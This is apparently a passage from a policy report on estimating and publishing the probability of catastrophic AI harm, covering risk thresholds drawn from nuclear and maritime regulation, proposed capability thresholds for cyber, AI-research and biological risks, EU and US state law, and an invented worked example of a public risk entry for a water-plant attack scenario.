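Collman and colleagues think the greater danger is giving no estimates at all. They reviewed five company frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and judged them unreasonably confident because they lacked numbers. A company that guards only against the dangers it has thought of and then carries on is assuming that everything else is safe enough. They want it to estimate the chance that it has overlooked a dangerous ability, that its tests have missed one, and that its safeguards will fail.

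They would accept very rough figures, such as "a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated". They argue that a guess to the nearest factor of ten is still useful, because a 20% chance of disaster and a 0.2% chance call for different decisions. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence, and they expect honest estimates to show that companies should stop. But a company that disagrees could best answer them by publishing its figures and reasons.

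Another argument for estimating probabilities numerically is that a company cannot avoid judging the probability, because releasing a model and holding it back are both choices. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that when a choice is unavoidable, the only option is to use rough and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement. Suppose a company believes releasing a model will save 100 lives and a catastrophe would kill a million people. If it values all lives equally and wants to save as many as possible, it should release the model only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

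The decision implies an upper limit on the probability, but it doesn't show that anyone knows what it is. A company could make the same decision if it believed the chance was 1 in 20,000 or one in a billion, or if it believed the chance was 1 in 100 and cared more about its profits than about other people's lives. Still, once the limit is explicit, outsiders can ask what evidence puts the risk below it.

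The case against numerical probabilities is strongest when a company uses a tiny figure to prove that its system is safe, and much weaker when the company publishes a rough estimate with its reasons. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even practitioners who reject probabilities have to claim that their preferred methods lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a claim about frequency. They also see a benefit in calculations that reveal how little ground there is for confidence.

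### Deciding without a single probability

An assessor who cannot give an exact figure can still publish something less precise, such as an upper bound. If 3,000 cautious and representative trials of the model's use produced no catastrophe, the assessor could estimate that the chance of catastrophe from a single use on that scale is below 1 in 1,000. The true chance could still be above or below the same company's break-even point of 1 in 10,000, so the result neither justifies the release nor shows that it would be too dangerous.

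The assessor could instead state a range and her confidence in it, as Littlewood and Strigini now emphasise. She also has to say how high the risk might be if she is wrong. If she is 90% confident that the risk is below 1 in 20,000, but it could otherwise be 1 in 100, the overall probability might be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the break-even point.

Using a set of probabilities requires weaker assumptions. The assessor keeps every figure that she cannot reasonably exclude, say from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, and doesn't decide which is more likely. The company could release the model if doing so were right at every probability in the set. Here, releasing it is right at the lowest figure but wrong at the highest, so she needs another rule. A cautious rule is to act on the highest figure, which here means waiting. This gives great power to whoever decides what belongs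 in the set, because including one pessimist's high estimate can be enough to delay the release.

Precautionary rules dispense with probabilities. Under the best-known one, a company compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad. The rule favours waiting if the worst result of releasing a model is a million deaths and the worst result of a delay is 100. But the model might have helped to stop a pandemic that will kill ten million. The rule then favours release, unless the company dismisses that scenario as too far-fetched, which is a rough judgement of probability. Carpenter and colleagues warn that being able to imagine the end of the world should not automatically lead to the strictest possible regulation.

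*Big Bang, Low Bar* considers a similar objection, known as Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities of huge disasters count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. The paper replies that claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This fairly describes many experts' estimates, but it will not persuade people who distrust those estimates.

Engineers can also try to make the unknown probability matter less. *Design for Validation* recommends building systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. For AI, that might mean keeping a model physically disconnected from a power grid instead of estimating how often it would misuse the connection. For software that nobody can validate, Littlewood and Strigini give the options of doing without it, using it with limited confidence, or openly setting looser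 requirements, at least at first. They consider loosening requirements a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding.

By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a model that has run safely for a total of 100,000 hours has an even chance of running safely for another 100,000, but only about a 1% chance of lasting ten million. A developer who releases a model gradually, learning from each stage, should therefore expand its use in modest steps rather than a hundredfold at once. This works for failures that people can survive and repair, but it gives no protection against a disaster they cannot recover from.

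## Risk thresholds, legal duties and the content of a public estimate

A company that puts a risk at 1 in 10,000 a year can't tell whether it may go ahead until someone decides how much risk is too much. Regulators of nuclear plants and dangerous goods set and published numerical limits decades ago. For AI, the law so far leaves that decision mostly to the companies.

### How other industries set limits

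British nuclear regulators divide a plant's yearly risk of killing any one member of the public into three regions (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). A risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

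Suppose each of 10,000 people near a plant has a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of dying because of it, which amounts to one death every five years on average. A new valve would halve the risk and so prevent one death every ten years. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the valve is worth $1 million a year. The operator must install it if it costs that much, and probably if it costs twice as much, but can refuse if it costs $100 million a year. Critics call the principle vague, and nobody can say exactly where between $2 million and $100 million a year the duty ends.

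In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals based on the risks people already face. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should raise its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident and their risk of dying of cancer by no more than 0.1% each. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of dying in an accident, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The Commission uses the goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

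Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year, but their limits for accidents that kill many people at once differ enormously. The last two rows below come from a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite.

| Who set the limit | What it covers | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
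|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear regulator | Death of one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| UK Health and Safety Commission | 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment | 1,000 deaths from fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI regulator who wanted to copy one would have to choose between them.

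Limits on individual risk alone would be a poor choice for AI. If AI gave each of the world's eight billion people a 1 in a million chance of dying each year, it would meet the usual limit for individuals. But the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, and the risk might consist entirely of a 1 in a million chance that everyone dies at once. So few people live near a nuclear plant that limiting each person's risk also limits total deaths. AI can affect everyone, so its limits also have to cover how many people a single event could kill.

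Maritime regulators are among the few that have worked out a risk limit by comparing harms with benefits. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airlines' revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific advances.

### Using risk limits to set capability limits

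Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI want AI companies to use risk thresholds much as the American nuclear regulator uses its safety goals. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find which abilities would push a system's risk above that limit. Those abilities would become its capability thresholds, and its day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on them.

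Suppose a company's risk limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and the assessor expects 20 groups a year to try. If a model can only explain textbook biology, each group has a 1 in a million chance of success, so the yearly risk is 1 in 50,000. If the model can also solve problems in the laboratory, each group's chance is 1 in 100,000 and the yearly risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. The company therefore makes laboratory problem-solving its capability threshold, and any model that reaches it must have safeguards that stop at least half of the attacks. Testers then only need to check whether a new model has that ability.

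The weakness is the figure of 20 groups. If the true number is 200, even the textbook model exceeds the limit, and the company has set its capability threshold too high. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For example, crossing one might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

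The best argument for a risk limit is that a company has to choose it before seeing the estimate. Without one, managers who want to release a model can decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. A limit also lets a company treat different dangers alike. If it chooses capability thresholds by intuition, it may accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without anyone noticing.

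A limit also gives the company a reason to understate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate. This would make cheating harder, but assessors who work separately may treat related steps as independent, as in the example of the skilled gangs.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its developers can't be responsible for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues reply that whoever sets a threshold has to define which harms count. They suggest that a threshold could include attacks carried out with a model but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to it. The period matters too, because a threshold for harm within 12 months would leave out harm from a weapon that takes three years to build.

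They also want marginal risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They warn against letting a company count its competitors' future models as part of the baseline, since each company could then be reckless because it expects the others to be.

### The Oxford meeting on risk tiers

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common standard. The resulting paper, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), proposes sorting AI systems into tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires.

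The tiers are defined by expected harm, which would put a frequent accident and a rare catastrophe in the same tier if their expected harm were equal. The accompanying example avoids this by giving separate probabilities for minor and serious harm. A system with an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while one with chances of 95% and 5% might not be.

Caputo and colleagues are more willing than Koessler and colleagues to do without numerical estimates for some dangers. They think estimates suit cyberattacks, because small attacks will probably come before large ones and organisations already report many attacks. They doubt that anyone can yet estimate the severity of losing control of AI. For dangers like this, assessors would describe a few representative scenarios in detail. The full scenario would define the top tier, and partial signs of it would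 define the lower tiers. If that proved impossible, assessors would rely on capabilities instead.

They also want a safety buffer that grows with the measurement error and the seriousness of the tier. If an estimate could be ten times too low and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the company would have to show an estimate below 1 in 100,000. This is sensible, but if the estimate could be a hundred times too low, the company would have to show one below 1 in a million, which the evidence for an AI system can rarely support. A large enough buffer therefore amounts to a ban until the science improves. That may be the right outcome for the most dangerous systems, but a regulator who wants a ban should say so openly.

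The sorting would start before training, with a forecast of what the system will be able to do, and continue after release. A model can move up a tier without changing, such as when someone finds a new way around its safeguards.

### A common minimum for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn company thresholds into numbers. It proposes a minimum threshold that every developer would have to meet and that outsiders could check in the same way everywhere. Companies could set stricter ones.

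For cyberattacks they start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from simple phishing to disruption of an entire country. For each kind, they multiply the extra attempts that AI makes possible by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage it does. In the case of ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds 10% to that number, 60% of the extra attempts succeed, and each success costs $4 million:

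5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60% comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which Mythos Preview completed in six out of ten tries. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online, but it depends heavily on who has access.

| Who can use the model | Extra expected harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, on their own computers | $135.8 billion |
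| Anyone, through the company's online service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the property damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophe. To get below that threshold, the company would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what they would have with open online use. The comparison is a helpful way to state what safeguards need to achieve, but it is loose because California's figure applies to one incident, while their figures cover a year of mostly small crimes. They chose most of the inputs themselves, including how much each restriction reduces access, and describe the results as illustrations.

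The threshold they propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Its lowest level applies once a model completes the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget, which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had done by April 2026. Higher levels would cover finding unknown vulnerabilities and breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

The dollar figures are a poor justification for this threshold. By the same calculation, a model that fails the simulated attack every time still adds $49.9 billion a year in harm, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other crimes that need little skill. Public access would therefore exceed the $1 billion benchmark long before a model reached the threshold. The threshold should be earlier if the harm estimates are right, and the only argument for it that doesn't depend on them is that a first complete attack marks a new stage.

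Anterola and colleagues also make a statistical slip. They require the lower confidence limit on the model's success rate to be above zero so that one lucky run won't trigger the threshold. But with the method they chose, the limit is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%. Requiring two or three successes would do what they intended.

### Automated research and biology

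For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues set a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. Progress crosses it by being at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months, whatever the cause. They don't estimate the harm from automated AI research, because it could make many other dangers worse and has no precedent.

Anterola and colleagues derived this from two companies' existing rules. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which produces one extra year of progress over a year. OpenAI's is a fivefold rate for "several months". If "several" means three, this also produces an extra year, because each month adds four extra months of progress. They conclude that every company could accept the fivefold version.

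The two rules match only in that one case. A company that progressed at four times the trend for two years would gain six extra years of progress and never trigger the common threshold. A test of Mythos Preview shows the difference. On a composite index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before its release, or about 44 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of about 16. That is 2.7 times the trend, which is below the common threshold of five but above Anthropic's factor of two. Anthropic's rule also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up. A threshold based on total extra progress would catch both a short burst and a long acceleration.

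For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence for any numerical estimate. Unlike cybercrime, sophisticated biological attacks have almost no history to check an estimate against. The tests are also incomplete. Models already score close to the maximum on planning questions, but these don't test the steps that stop most attackers, which require materials and practical skill. In Anthropic's trials of the whole process, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

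Forecasters have estimated biological risks anyway, including a 0.3% chance of a deadly human-caused epidemic in 2028. People disagree about such estimates partly because they need them for different purposes. A government can use a rough forecast to decide how much to spend on vaccines, but a company that loses the right to release a product will want stronger evidence. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future biological threshold might apply when AI doubles attackers' chance of success, but a doubling means little without a baseline.

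### Who should decide

Developers know the most about their models and can quickly change a risk limit that turns out to be wrong. But they also profit from a loose limit, while people outside the company bear most of the risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, and Caputo and colleagues think governments and public deliberation should decide it.

Regulators also have practical advantages. Only a body with authority over every developer can divide a limit on total risk among them, as aviation regulators divided an airliner's risk limit among its possible failures. Governments also know things that companies don't, such as how many terrorist groups are looking for weapons.

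Regulators may know too little about the technology, or may come to depend on the companies they oversee. A national regulator also represents only some of the people at risk, since an engineered epidemic would spread across borders. These problems are reasons to have outside experts check the regulator's work and to seek international agreement, but they don't make a company's board more representative.

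The public can help choose the risk limit, even though it can't vote on every model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on its safety goals, and an AI regulator could ask a representative group of citizens how much risk they would accept for faster medical research. Governments should set the limit after such a consultation, developers should estimate the risk, and outsiders whom the developers can't dismiss should check the estimate. Until governments act, each developer should publish its own limit, because otherwise nobody outside the company can see what limit it is using.

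### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a probability estimate. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), among whose working group chairs were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Signing is voluntary and doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law.

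The Code requires signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and estimate "the probability and severity of harm". The estimate need not be numerical. The Code's examples include "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", and simply "moderate".

Before releasing a model, signatories must also determine that its risks are acceptable. They do this with measurable tiers, which they must define by the model's capabilities and may supplement with risk estimates. They must add a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail. If a risk is not acceptable, they can't proceed until they have reduced it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies still choose the acceptable level themselves, but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust it just before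 a release.

The company must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with the results. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include its risk estimates, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and supply at least five random samples from each relevant test. This is most of what an outsider would need to check a rating, but the public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

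California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses catastrophic risk and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption should reassure companies that worry about publishing an honest estimate and later being proved wrong.

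California's law neither requires a numerical probability nor sets a limit on risk. Anterola and colleagues note that the state can penalize developers for breaking their own frameworks but not for missing a standard shared by all companies. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach and doesn't require a numerical probability either. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

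Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits. An auditor can be very useful for checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. But if the company promised only to keep risk "acceptable", an auditor who checks it against its own promises has no figure to test.

### An example of a public entry

The entry below is for the imaginary developer whose models might help criminals attack a city's water supply. It uses the likelihood levels and the severity column from the earlier risk matrix, and all its figures are invented.

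| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminals use one of the company's models to take over a city's water-treatment plant, and contaminated water kills people before engineers notice |
| Severity | 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, counting everyone who dies within a year because of the contamination |
| Likelihood | Low (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year). The estimate is 1 in 8,000, with a 90% range from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 2,500 |
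| Period and systems | Calendar year 2027, all of the company's models together, with current safeguards |
| Absolute risk | 1 in 1,000 from all attackers, whatever tools they use. It would be 1 in 1,500 if every developer had this company's safeguards |
| Marginal risk | 1 in 16,000, because about half of the attackers would otherwise succeed with a competitor's model |
| Evidence | One serious attempt every five years, from incident records. Safeguards fail 1 time in 10, from 500 attempts by outside testers. Attackers then gain control 1 time in 20, from trials on a replica plant. Engineers then react too late to prevent 1,000 deaths 1 time in 8, according to eight water engineers |
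| Main doubt | Real attackers may be more persistent than the testers. If safeguards fail half the time, the risk is 1 in 1,600 |
| Threshold | A regulator treats more than 1 in 5,000 a year as intolerable. Between that and 1 in 500,000, the company must reduce the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Decision | Continue to offer the models, and introduce identity checks for users who ask about industrial control systems by March |
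| What would change the rating | Testers get past the safeguards more than 1 time in 6, police confirm an attack in which a model helped to gain control of a plant, or the company releases a more capable model |

A reader can reproduce the central estimate by multiplying the four figures in the evidence row (1/5 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/8). She can also see why it would matter if testers got past the safeguards 1 time in 6, because the risk reaches the regulator's limit at roughly that failure rate. If she thinks serious attempts happen every year, she can replace the 1/5 with 1 and get 1 in 1,600.

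The estimate is the average over the company's range. The middle of the range is lower, about 1 in 15,000, and a company that reported it instead could call the same risk "very low". If the company's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is still about a 16% chance that the true frequency is above the limit. The decision therefore depends on how large a safety margin the regulator wants. If the regulator wanted a margin of a factor of two, the estimate would have to be below 1 in 10,000, and the company would have to improve its safeguards before continuing.

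The company also needs an entry for attacks that kill more than 10,000 people, and a total for all of its scenarios. Without the total, it could keep every entry below the limit by splitting its risks into narrower scenarios.

### What the company can keep secret

Some of the evidence behind this entry would help an attacker, so the company should withhold the requests that got past its safeguards, the weaknesses of the replica plant, and the steps at which the model was most useful. It can still publish the probability, the number of tests and the threshold. If the exact failure rate of its safeguards would show attackers which company's model to choose, the company could publish a range, such as 5% to 20%, and give the exact figure to the regulator.

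California's rules on redaction are a good starting point. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full version, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. An investigator could then confirm that the company had not rewritten its evidence after an attack.

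Outsiders still have to trust a reviewer who has read the secret part. She should estimate the probability herself before she sees the company's figure. The company would then publish both figures, with her explanation of any large difference and of how much her figure depends on the secret material. If the company says 1 in 8,000 and she says 1 in 900, readers will know not to rely on the company's rating, even though they can't find out exactly why.
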